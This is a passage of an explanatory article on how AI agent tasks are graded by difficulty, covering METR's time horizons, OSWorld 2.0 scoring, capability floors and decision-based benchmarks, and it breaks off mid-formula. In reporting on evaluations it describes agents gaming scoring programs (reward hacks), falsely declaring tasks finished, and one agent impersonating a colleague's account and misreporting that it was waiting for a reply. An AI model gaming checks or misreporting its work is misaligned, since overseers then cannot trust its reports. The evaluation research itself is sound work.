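# Sorting long AI agent tasks by difficulty and setting minimum capability levels for deployment

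## What long-horizon agent tasks are and why they are sorted by difficulty

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take several steps towards a goal, such as searching a mailbox, editing a file, or running a program and acting on the result. Developers and independent evaluators test agents on collections of tasks with known success criteria. Some of these tasks take a skilled person two minutes and others take hours, and an agent that completes many of the short ones may finish none of the long ones. An overall average would not show this difference, so evaluators sort tasks by difficulty and report a result for each group. An organisation that plans to use an agent can then check how it performs on the relevant kind of work.

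Researchers have never agreed on what counts as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the disagreement back to the 1970s and finds that the leading companies still define the term differently. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether the model directs its own process and use of tools. The plain definition above is enough for testing, because it names the two things that every test exercises together, the model and the software that lets it act.

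### One task from instruction to score

*OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) presents 108 office and professional tasks that an agent carries out on a real desktop computer. In Task 008, the user has attended a conference and given a talk at Stanford, and wants to be reimbursed for the registration fee, flights and accommodation. The agent must file the claim in a reimbursement portal, following a written guideline that is already open on the screen. The receipts are in the user's mailbox, the charges are in a bank account, and the user's personal details are in an earlier claim.

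The run that XLANG Lab published took 493 steps in five applications. The agent first scrolled through the guideline to the account codes, which differ by type of expense and which nobody could guess. It turned to the mailbox at step 10. At step 102 it opened a receipt for a four-night stay, which lists the nightly rate, a service fee and taxes before the total of $2,353.99. Only the total belongs in the claim. At step 139 it went back to the earlier claim for the employee number and cost centre, which appear nowhere else. It checked the amounts against the bank records at step 249, wrote a short program at step 274 to assemble three supporting documents, and submitted the claim at step 492.

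An automatic grader then scored the result by comparing what the agent had left behind with a list of requirements, or checkpoints. A grader is a program, sometimes with a second language model to judge the parts that code cannot check. Tasks in this suite have about 27 checkpoints on average. The expense claim earned partial credit of 0.76 because a per-diem location was wrong and some images were missing from the attachments. The completion rate counts this attempt as a failure because it includes only attempts that meet every requirement and score 1.00. Across the suite, the best configuration in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 with its highest reasoning setting, earned 54.8% partial credit but completed 20.6% of the tasks.

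Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines most of this field's vocabulary, which is fairly stable. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and a suite is a collection of tasks. Each run at a task is an attempt, which Anthropic calls a "trial". Because a model's output can vary between runs, evaluators usually run several attempts per task. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, runs six per task for its ongoing series of measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

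Anthropic also separates the transcript, the full record of an attempt, from the outcome, the state of the world at the end. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the grader should look for the reservation in the airline's database. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a suite of command-line tasks, 92% of the agents' declarations of being finished came from runs that never passed the check. Graders also make mistakes. In a flight-booking task Anthropic describes, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better, but it failed the task as written.

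The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies the tools, memory and loop. A test of an agent always measures the model and scaffold together, and their effects are hard to separate afterwards. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on the same assistant questions. On the harder questions, the strongest Anthropic model in the study gained the most from the more structured scaffolds, contrary to Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. A score is therefore incomplete unless the scaffold is named, even for a better model.

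### Human time, steps, clock time and decisions

People call a task "long" in at least four senses, and the senses come apart quickly.

METR measures a task's difficulty by its human time, which is how long a skilled person takes to do it, and finds this mostly by timing hired professionals. Its main figure for an agent, the time horizon, is the human time of tasks at which the agent is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, such as 50%. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour time horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours. They are faster in large part because they take fewer actions, often writing in one go what a programmer would write in several rounds.

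The number of steps an agent takes describes its run and only indirectly the task, since an agent can spend fifty actions failing at a short, simple task. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by counting the fewest actions an ideal agent would need. By this count, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight actions, however many a particular agent uses.

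*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Only two of its 98 logged actions changed anything outside the agent, and both were mistakes.

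Step counts also depend on the scaffold. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 190 steps per task when it could make only one tool call per step. When it could batch several calls into a step on the same tasks, the average fell to 103 steps, although the number of tool calls rose to 482.

Clock time is the number of steps multiplied by the average time per step. XLANG Lab's set-up pauses for three seconds after every action, so over 493 steps the pauses alone would take about 25 minutes. METR does not publish its agents' running times, because they vary so much with the company that hosts the model and the exact set-up. Comparing agents by steps as well as clock time helps show whether one finishes sooner only because its steps are quicker. Of the 36 tasks GPT-6-astra solved in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, it solved 34 within the first of the three hours allowed. It also solved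 22 tasks within 50 steps, against 14 for the next-best model, so quick steps don't fully explain its early finishes.

Decision complexity is how many dependent choices a task requires, and how much hidden, conflicting or changing information those choices rely on. The expense claim is quite complex in this sense because the cost centre is hidden in an old document and the right entry for each line depends on a rule the agent read hundreds of steps earlier. Decision complexity is separate from length. Wang, Wen and colleagues point to a simulated vending business in which runs exceed 20 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) while the individual decisions stay simple. By contrast, *AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) gave agents at most ten steps to plan under constraints that persist throughout the task, and GPT-5, a model from 2025, passed 10% of the time.

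METR describes a long-horizon task as one coherent piece of work with many dependent steps that cannot be split into independent parts. Debugging a complex system is an example, because each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Someone who solves a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems, however, has done a one-hour task a thousand times, since a thousand people, or a thousand parallel copies of a model, could split the work and finish in an hour. Wang, Wen and colleagues give a similar definition that doesn't mention hours, in which the outcome has to depend on retaining information, keeping track of dependencies, or recovering from errors over repeated interactions.

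Researchers use "long horizon" more loosely than this suggests. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of the field, defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions it requires and keeps "time horizon" for METR's measure, so "long horizon" can refer to either. Wang, Bai and colleagues lengthen their tasks in two ways, one of which is to join several independent tasks into a single assignment. By METR's test, most of the resulting assignments would not count as long, apart from the extra work of keeping track of several goals. Readers who see a claim that agents fail on long-horizon tasks should check which kind of length the evaluators varied.

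### Two ways to grade a task

Evaluators grade a task's difficulty mainly by how long it takes a human or by the decisions it requires. Either way, they group tasks of similar difficulty into levels and report each level's results together.

Grading tasks by time is simpler than grading them by decisions. XLANG Lab labels its tasks easy if a skilled user needs less than 30 minutes, medium up to two hours, and hard beyond that. Grading by decisions requires a theory of what makes a task demanding. Karmakar and Chatterjee arrange 30 tasks in six levels, each of which adds one demand to the last. The levels start with following an instruction without tools, then add a single tool call, then a chain of two, and so on up to the planning tasks. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) instead varies the number of hidden slots in a task and the number of decoy options, and even strong models did worse as either increased.

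Tasks are sorted by difficulty because an overall success rate doesn't show how much performance varies between easy and hard tasks. In XLANG Lab's results, GPT-5.5 completed 15 of the 108 tasks, or about 14%. It completed six of the 25 tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of the 17 that take 163 minutes or more. A firm with only three-hour jobs to hand over would be badly misled by the 14% figure.

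Neither grading captures everything that makes a task hard for an agent. XLANG Lab compared its time labels with the agents' average partial scores and found that 76% of the tasks that are hard for people were also hard for agents, but only 11% of the tasks that are easy for people were easy for agents, and 44% were hard. In one of the suite's tasks, an advertisement drifts across a hotel-booking page. A person closes it without thinking, but an agent that works from screenshots clicks where the button used to be. Both gradings would rank this task among the easiest because it is short and involves very few decisions.

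### Capability floors, floor effects and danger thresholds

Reporting results by difficulty level makes it possible to set a capability floor. Here, that means the lowest success rate an agent must reach on a stated class of tasks, with stated confidence, before a given use. A finance department might require an agent to complete 95% of claims like Task 008 before letting it file any without review. The stated confidence matters because a test is only a sample. Karmakar and Chatterjee credit a model with reaching 80% only if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is at least 80%. Two models that passed 84% of runs on two-tool chains did not qualify because their intervals reached down to 78%.

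The phrase has no single standard definition. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026), by Bousetouane of the company ProofAgent.ai, comes close to the sense above. It proposes a readiness score in which too little capability for the risk of the intended use blocks release, whatever the other components add up to. Enough capability does not guarantee release, because the scheme also requires evidence about compliance, monitoring and ownership. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) instead uses "floor for agent capabilities" to mean the lowest level of a descriptive scale. *CogArena* (2026), which puts agents through behavioural experiments, reports a "chance floor", the score of a script that presses valid keys at random. That script averaged about 31 on the suite's composite score, which shows that the bottom of a scale need not be zero.

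A floor effect occurs when a test is so hard for the agents taking it that they all score near zero and their scores no longer distinguish them. On the longest tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0*, all four models in the breakdown by length completed nothing, although they completed 8% to 24% of the shortest tasks. The longest group has only 17 tasks, so a score of zero is weak evidence that a model's true success rate is near zero. If every task in the group had the same chance of success, a model with a true rate as high as 16% would still complete none of them about one time in twenty. Whether a floor effect appears depends on the agents as much as on the test. On *AgentCE-Bench*, the smallest model scored 0.6% overall and the best scored 84.9%. When a capable model scores zero on a task over many attempts, Anthropic advises checking the task first, since a broken specification or grader is the more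 likely cause.

Unlike a capability floor, a danger threshold is a capability level that calls for stronger safeguards or limits on release once a model reaches it. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* describes how AI developers' safety frameworks increasingly take this "if-then" form, in which reaching a defined capability triggers a measure fixed in advance. The same test can serve both purposes, but a score that is too high is the more serious error for a capability floor, because it admits an agent that will fail at the work, while a score that is too low is more serious for a danger threshold. A poor scaffold or a tight step limit can easily produce a score that is too low.

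## Human completion time and the time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of agents by the length of the tasks they can do. It summarizes results on a few hundred tasks as one figure in minutes or hours, which a reader with no background in testing can understand. METR calculates it from how long each task takes skilled people and how often an agent succeeds at it. The human times are noisy and, for the longest tasks, mostly missing, which causes much of the uncertainty about the horizons.

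### Timing people

The suite METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A typical task is to implement a function or train a classifier, and each task comes with a program that scores the result. According to a March 2026 METR research note, 157 of the tasks come from a collection called HCAST, 66 are very short tasks, and five come from RE-Bench, a set of optimisation problems in AI research.

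METR hires professionals from these fields, with about five years of experience on average, to time its tasks. It asks them to finish as quickly as they can and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data by two Berkeley statisticians, reports that there are usually about four human attempts per task.

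METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish a task in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, which is two hours. The ordinary average would be two hours and 20 minutes, because the slowest time pulls it up. In a geometric mean, taking twice as long and taking half as long cancel out, which suits a scale measured in doublings. METR excludes failed attempts, so a fourth person who gave up after six hours would not change the two-hour figure.

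For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable human time, often because too few people succeeded. It substitutes an expert's estimate or the time someone needed while checking the task for errors. In its research note, METR compares estimates with measured times on tasks that have both, and suggests that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. A task estimated at four hours could easily take one hour or 16. Single timed attempts are only a little better, with 80% within a factor of about three, although averaging several attempts reduces the error.

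METR's human participants are also new to each task. They haven't seen the code before and can't ask a colleague why it was written that way, so METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. A two-hour horizon therefore means two hours of a newcomer's work. An employee who already knows the project would often be faster, and METR thinks its human times probably overstate how long an expert would need in an ordinary working day.

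### From an agent's runs to a horizon

METR tries each new model on a small development set, where its staff choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the agent on the full test set, currently six times per task, up to a limit on time and tokens. The data behind the March research note typically had eight runs per task. Afterwards METR looks for reward hacks, which are runs that passed by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task. Keyword searches and language models flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers decide whether to change the score. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks per model.

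The result is a pass or a fail for every run, and a human time for every task. METR fits a curve to these data for each agent separately:

log-odds of success = b (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here t is the task's human time and h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero when p is 50% and positive when p is higher. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero, so the predicted success rate is 50%. The slope b is how much the log-odds fall each time t doubles.

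Suppose an agent has a horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon. The log-odds of success are therefore 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, for a success rate of 1/(1 + e^−1.2), or about 77%.

| Human time of the task | Doublings from four hours | Log-odds | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 shorter | 2.4 | 92% |
| 1 hour | 2 shorter | 1.2 | 77% |
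| 4 hours | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1 longer | −0.6 | 35% |
| 16 hours | 2 longer | −1.2 | 23% |

To find the horizon for any other success rate, solve the formula for t. A success rate of 80% corresponds to log-odds of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, and four hours halved 2.31 times is about 48 minutes. The same agent can thus have a "four-hour" or a "48-minute" horizon, depending on how often it has to succeed. (METR's own formula uses natural logarithms, where the slope of this curve would be 0.87 instead of 0.6. The predictions are identical.)

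METR chooses the h and b that make the observed passes and fails most probable. The suite has about 80 families of similar tasks, and METR weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. To compute confidence intervals, METR randomly resamples the families, then the tasks within them, then the attempts, and refits the curve. It repeats this many times. The interval shows how much the estimated horizon would vary with a somewhat different set of tasks.

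A curve with only two adjustable numbers is easy to explain but can behave oddly. It predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, such as a 99% pass rate on one-minute tasks for the agent in the example. Real agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and the fitting procedure can account for those failures only by flattening the whole curve. METR tested the effect on Claude Opus 4.6 by counting all its failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes. Although this change only improved the agent's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

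In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) points out that an agent can lower its 80% horizon by getting better at tasks it rarely passes, because those extra successes also flatten the curve. METR would prefer a more flexible curve but kept the simple one, partly so that people could understand the method and partly because the 80% figure began as little more than a robustness check.

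METR tried around ten alternatives to the standard curve on Opus 4.6, the model most sensitive to the choice of curve. The 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of two. Most alternatives gave a lower 50% horizon and a higher 80% horizon than the standard curve. A simpler version, in which all agents share a single slope, best predicted results on task families not used to fit it.

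Critics outside METR disagree about the direction of the error in the 80% horizon. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026) argues that the published 80% horizons are about ten times too high, because they describe tasks of typical difficulty for their length and unusually hard tasks lower the true figure. Both analyses agree that the 80% horizon depends heavily on statistical choices, so an organisation that needs 80% reliability should not take the horizon from the published curve.

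Until 3 March 2026, METR's software also contained an error, a penalty term that made all the curves slightly too flat. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed those of earlier models less. The error affected the strongest agents more because few tasks in the suite are hard enough to determine the far end of their curves.

An agent with a two-hour horizon can pass some two-hour tasks every time and fail others every time, rather than having an even chance at each. METR looked at GPT-5, which then had a measured horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 passed about a third of them every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern in the whole data set. All of a model's runs at a given task had the same result in 83% of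 cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent, as the standard curve assumes. Six runs at one task therefore provide much less information than single runs at six different tasks.

### Time Horizon 1.1

In March 2025, METR published its first time horizons and found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, updated the task suite behind those figures. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, which brought the total from 170 to 228, and revised another 53. Most of the revised or removed tasks had confusing descriptions, were easy to reward-hack, or had scoring errors.

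The new suite was mainly meant to include more long tasks. The number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and relied on estimates for the other 26. The old suite had six timed tasks of that length, so the evidence from timing people on long tasks shrank slightly.

METR re-estimated 14 models on the new suite. The table shows seven of them, with horizons in minutes and confidence intervals in parentheses.

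| Model | Old suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) | +55% |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44 to 144) | 101 (58 to 170) | +18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) | +7% |
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) | −57% |
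| GPT-4 (version 0314) | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) | −35% |

Adding more long tasks made the estimates for strong models more precise. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, though the interval is still wide. Almost all the new estimates lie inside the old intervals. The exception in the table is the 1106 version of GPT-4, whose new estimate is just below its old lower limit.

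METR also moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a framework developed by the UK AI Security Institute. This had a smaller effect. On the new suite, o3 had a horizon of 116 minutes under Vivaria and 119 under Inspect. The differences were larger on the old tasks, where o3's horizon was 94 minutes under Vivaria and 78 under Inspect. METR suspects that Vivaria's scaffold suited some models slightly better.

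The new suite also made progress appear faster. Estimates for old models fell and those for recent models rose, so the trend line became steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131. Horizons would grow by a factor of about 4.6 in a year at the old rate and nearly seven at the new one, even though the two suites were used to test largely the same models. For models released since 2024, the doubling time fell from 109 days to 89. The figure for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models instead of retesting them, so this is weaker evidence of stability than it seems.

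METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It had no strict rule for choosing tasks and added those that had passed its quality checks since the first release. A time horizon therefore depends on the task suite used to measure it. The March research note calls the selection of tasks the most important source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

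A few tasks can greatly change a model's estimated time horizon. When METR left out the 34 public tasks, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from just under 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. The drop came almost entirely from the handful of RE-Bench problems, which involve optimisation work at which Opus 4.6 seems especially good. METR concluded that the influence of a few tasks probably explained the drop, and it found no sign of cheating.

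### Why readings above 16 hours became unreliable

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its public chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite. In its February progress report, METR (2026) had already described even the expanded suite as nearly saturated, meaning the best agents passed most of it, and said that measuring stronger models would require longer tasks.

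Evaluators need tasks on both sides of a 50% horizon to estimate it well, including a good number that the agent fails. No task in the suite takes a person more than 30 hours, so the tasks extend less than one doubling above a horizon near 16 hours. Under the worked formula with a slope of 0.6, an agent with a 16-hour horizon should pass 65% of eight-hour tasks and 37% of 30-hour tasks. An agent with a 32-hour horizon should pass 77% and 51%. The second agent is twice as good on METR's scale, but the two would differ by only about four passes on the 31 longest tasks. Luck or a few unsuitable tasks could produce or hide a difference that small.

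Cotra (2026), who works at METR, describes the effect in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper limit is more than twice the length of the longest task, so it depends entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. Cotra does not take the 12-hour figure literally and says it is hard to tell different levels of ability apart in this range.

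Noise in the human completion times can inflate the longest time horizons, because the largest of many noisy measurements tend to be overestimates. Some of the tasks with the longest listed times are therefore probably much shorter, and an agent that passes them gets too much credit. METR tried treating every task above eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered recent 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. It also added more noise to the human times and extrapolated backwards to estimate the result without noise. This suggested a reduction of about 30% for the leading models, though METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

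METR published a larger suite on 20 November 2026. In the full title of the accompanying post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than any in the original suite, as well as more open-ended tasks that require judgement, on which the models did less well.

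Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives the main results. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks that the best models can complete has been doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year. In days, 3.6 months is about 110, which falls between the two recent rates from Time Horizon 1.1, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 for models since 2024. The new result therefore fits the earlier measurements, although the suite and the set of models have both changed. (News reports sometimes give four months as the finding of METR's original chart. The original figure was seven months, and four is close to the rate that METR later calculated for models since 2023.)

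The longer tasks restore some room above the strongest agents, so a week-long horizon now falls within the test's range. But they also make human times harder to measure, and Faisal notes that most of those in the new suite are estimates. In January, METR had timed people on five of its 31 longest tasks. Timing a week-long task requires several professionals to spend a week each on it, with no guarantee that any of them will succeed. The GPT-6 Astra result is good evidence that the model can complete very long, checkable tasks, but much weaker evidence for a precise number of hours.

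### Equal ratios of time and unequal steps in difficulty

METR plots its time horizons on a scale where each doubling takes up the same height, so a model that goes from three minutes to 30 rises as far on the chart as one that goes from 30 minutes to five hours. In an October 2026 paper, Nguyen and Fithian found that these two steps do not represent the same amount of progress.

They used item response theory, which psychologists and educational testers developed for examinations. Suppose several hundred students sit tests that share some questions. A student who passes 60% may be able or may have had easy questions, and a question that most students fail may be hard or may have met weak students. Item response theory estimates both sides together from the table of passes and fails. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, each test-taker has one number for ability and each question has one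 number for difficulty:

log-odds of success = ability − difficulty

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. It rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty and falls to 27% when ability is one unit below. The chance depends only on the difference between the two, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

METR's curve is a special case of this model if all agents share one slope. The agent's ability is then b log₂ h, and the task's difficulty is b log₂ t. Under this formula, difficulty rises by the same amount whenever the human time doubles, whether from one minute to two or from eight hours to 16. Two tasks with the same human time are also equally difficult.

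Nguyen and Fithian dropped both assumptions and estimated the relationship from the data. In their model, a task's difficulty is the sum of three parts. The first is a smooth function of human completion time that need not be linear but never decreases, and it is the same for all agents. The second is specific to the task's family, and the third to the task itself. The model also accounts for an agent's tendency to repeat its success or failure when it retries a task. They fitted it to the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks.

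The function was close to a straight line over most of the range, as METR had assumed, but nearly flat between about two and 30 minutes. On average, tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take two or three.

The same tenfold increase in time horizon can require very different gains in ability. Suppose, as an invented example, that average difficulty rises by 0.2 between three-minute and 30-minute tasks, and by 2.0 between 30-minute and five-hour tasks. A model with a three-minute horizon then needs 0.2 more ability to reach a 30-minute horizon, enough to raise its chance of success on a given task from 50% to 55%. Going from 30 minutes to five hours takes a gain of 2.0, enough to raise a 50% chance to 88%.

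When a model's horizon lies in the flat stretch, a small change in its results can also move the horizon a lot. This affected models with horizons of about 2 to 15 minutes. For some of them, the new estimates lie outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. For GPT-4o, among other models, the flexible curve fits the observed success rates visibly better than the standard one.

A more flexible model will nearly always fit the data it was built on more closely, so Nguyen and Fithian tested theirs on tasks that had not been used to fit it. They divided the task families into five groups, fitted the model to four and predicted the results on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. Their model's predictions were better than those of the shared-slope curve, the best of METR's own alternatives, on all 12 measures of accuracy. METR had tried flexible curves before without success, probably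 because it fitted a separate curve for each agent and had too little data to determine the shape of each.

Much of the improvement came from the older models in the flat stretch. The correction matters less for the leading models of 2026, which have horizons of many hours, where the relationship is close to linear. Nguyen and Fithian also do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They found that the ability numbers from their model, after rescaling, almost coincide with METR's published chart and match it more closely than their own corrected time horizons do. The chart may therefore represent ability in the Rasch sense better than it represents time. METR's simple curve uses results from the whole suite, so the flat stretch has little effect on its ranking of the models.

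Nobody knows how difficulty rises with human time beyond 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should continue the straight line, and there could be another flat stretch or a steep one. If a one-month task is hardly more difficult than a one-week task, a modest improvement could move horizons from one week to one month. A steep stretch would make steady improvement look like a plateau. METR's standard curve would not reveal either, because it assumes a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing a plot of difficulty against human time with every set of horizons, so that readers can see where difficulty rises slowly and where it rises steeply.

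Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, takes the objection further. Claims that AI is improving exponentially, or that a new model is a big leap, require a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of heat. Lewis argues that no such scale exists for AI capability, because every available measure tracks something related to capability and may distort it. Nguyen and Fithian's result is a concrete example of this problem in time horizons. The objection doesn't affect the everyday use of a horizon, which doesn't require comparing one improvement with another. Somebody who wants to know whether an agent can be expected to finish two-hour tasks of this kind needs only the success rate at two hours.

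### Uncertainty in the human times

Nguyen and Fithian took METR's human completion times as given, as METR does in its standard curve. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published on the forum LessWrong on 29 November 2026, instead carries the uncertainty in those times through to the final results. This uncertainty comes from failed human attempts, averages based on very few people, and tasks whose times were estimated rather than measured.

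The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. Their confidence intervals became 14% wider when the analysis included the uncertainty in the human times. If all the human times are wrong in the same direction by the usual spread between people, the horizons change by a factor of 2.3. For a measured horizon of ten hours, the true value could then be anywhere from about four to 23 hours. METR's own estimate of the spread between people is similar, a factor of about 2.2.

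The formula implies that errors in the human times should affect the trend less than the levels. If every human time in the suite were twice as long as METR believes, log₂ t would be one unit higher for every task, and the fitted log₂ h would be one unit higher for every agent. The whole chart would move up by one doubling, but the slope of the trend would stay the same. Even a large error by a constant factor therefore wouldn't affect a forecast of how fast horizons grow, but it would matter to someone deciding whether to give an agent four-hour jobs, because that decision depends on the level.

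Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. When METR uses only successful times, it leaves out the people who would have needed longest, so the task looks shorter than it would for an average member of the group. METR believes that other errors work in the opposite direction, because its times are too long for an expert who knows the project and noise exaggerates the length of the longest tasks. Each of these errors could be a few tens of per cent or more, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

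METR may have assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time. Stronger people would finish faster, so the hard tasks would appear shorter relative to the easy ones than they should, and progress would look slower than it has been. METR does say that its contractors for software tasks had more experience than those for machine learning and cybersecurity. ErnestScribbler had no data to test for this bias and has asked METR for the records that would settle the question.

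### The limits METR states

METR warns that a time horizon applies only to the kinds of work in its task suite. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. When it measured horizons in other domains, it found similar exponential trends but quite different horizon lengths. An agent with an eight-hour horizon in software could have a horizon of minutes in another field.

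The tasks are also cleaner than most work. They come with complete instructions and a clear success criterion that a program can check, and they don't require the agent to deal with other people. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check. For this reason, and because its human times come from people new to the project, METR says an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can do every job with an eight-hour day.

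METR's chart is not a complete record of the best models either. METR has limited staff and skips some releases, and a long time can pass between the start of a measurement and its publication. In the version of the page with the May notice, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 had no published horizon. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, which would require many more very short tasks and would be highly sensitive to any broken ones.

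Human time may be the wrong measure of difficulty for some kinds of work. A time horizon is meaningful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for agents. Nguyen and Fithian found that this relationship is strong across METR's software suite as a whole, despite the flat stretch. But METR found only a low correlation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and questioned whether the metric was sound there. Nguyen and Fithian also cite Mertens and colleagues (2026), who found that human time predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. An organisation that wants to grade its own tasks by length should first check, on a sample of them, that its agents fail more often as human time increases.

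## Grading tasks by the decisions they require

The time a person needs to complete a task doesn't show what makes it hard. Two one-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent if one is a series of routine edits and the other depends on a rule in an old document. To measure this difference, researchers can generate artificial tasks with a known number of decisions or label the kinds of decisions that realistic tasks require. Generated tasks give cleaner measurements, but realistic tasks are closer to the work that organisations want to give agents.

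### Hidden slots and decoys

The tasks in *AgentCE-Bench* are incomplete plans, such as course timetables, weekly menus, staff rotas and travel itineraries. Each plan is a grid of five rows and seven columns with some cells already filled, and the agent has to fill the rest, called hidden slots. Each hidden slot has 25 candidates, only one of which is correct. Each slot has its own local rules, such as a maximum price, and the whole grid must also satisfy global rules, such as a minimum number of credits and a maximum total cost.

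Most wrong candidates break a local rule, so the agent can reject them by looking at one slot. The rest are decoys, which satisfy the local rules but break a global rule once the agent has filled the other slots. The designers set the number of hidden slots separately from the total number of decoys (the decoy budget). They describe a range of 1 to 17 hidden slots and up to 10 decoys, but their main results go up to 21 hidden slots and 25 decoys.

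An invented example shows how a decoy works. A timetable has two empty slots, and the courses that fill them must together cost at most $800 and carry at least seven credits. The first course can cost at most $460, and the second can have a difficulty of at most 3.

| Slot | Course | Price | Credits | Difficulty | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | $380 | 4 | 1 | Correct |
| 1 | B | $450 | 4 | 3 | Decoy |
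| 1 | C | $490 | 4 | 2 | Breaks the price rule |
| 2 | D | $420 | 3 | 2 | Correct |
| 2 | E | $410 | 2 | 2 | Decoy |
| 2 | F | $300 | 3 | 5 | Breaks the difficulty rule |

The agent can discard C and F immediately, which leaves four combinations. Only A and D meet both requirements, costing exactly $800 and bringing seven credits. B and D cost too much at $870, A and E bring only six credits, and B and E cost too much and bring too few credits. An agent that looks only at the first slot has no reason to reject B, which is within its price limit and leaves $350 for the other course. The agent can see the mistake only at the second slot, where both remaining courses cost more than $350, and it then has to go back and change its first choice.

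If slot s has b_s decoys, the number of combinations that pass every local rule is

(1 + b₁) × (1 + b₂) × … × (1 + b_H)

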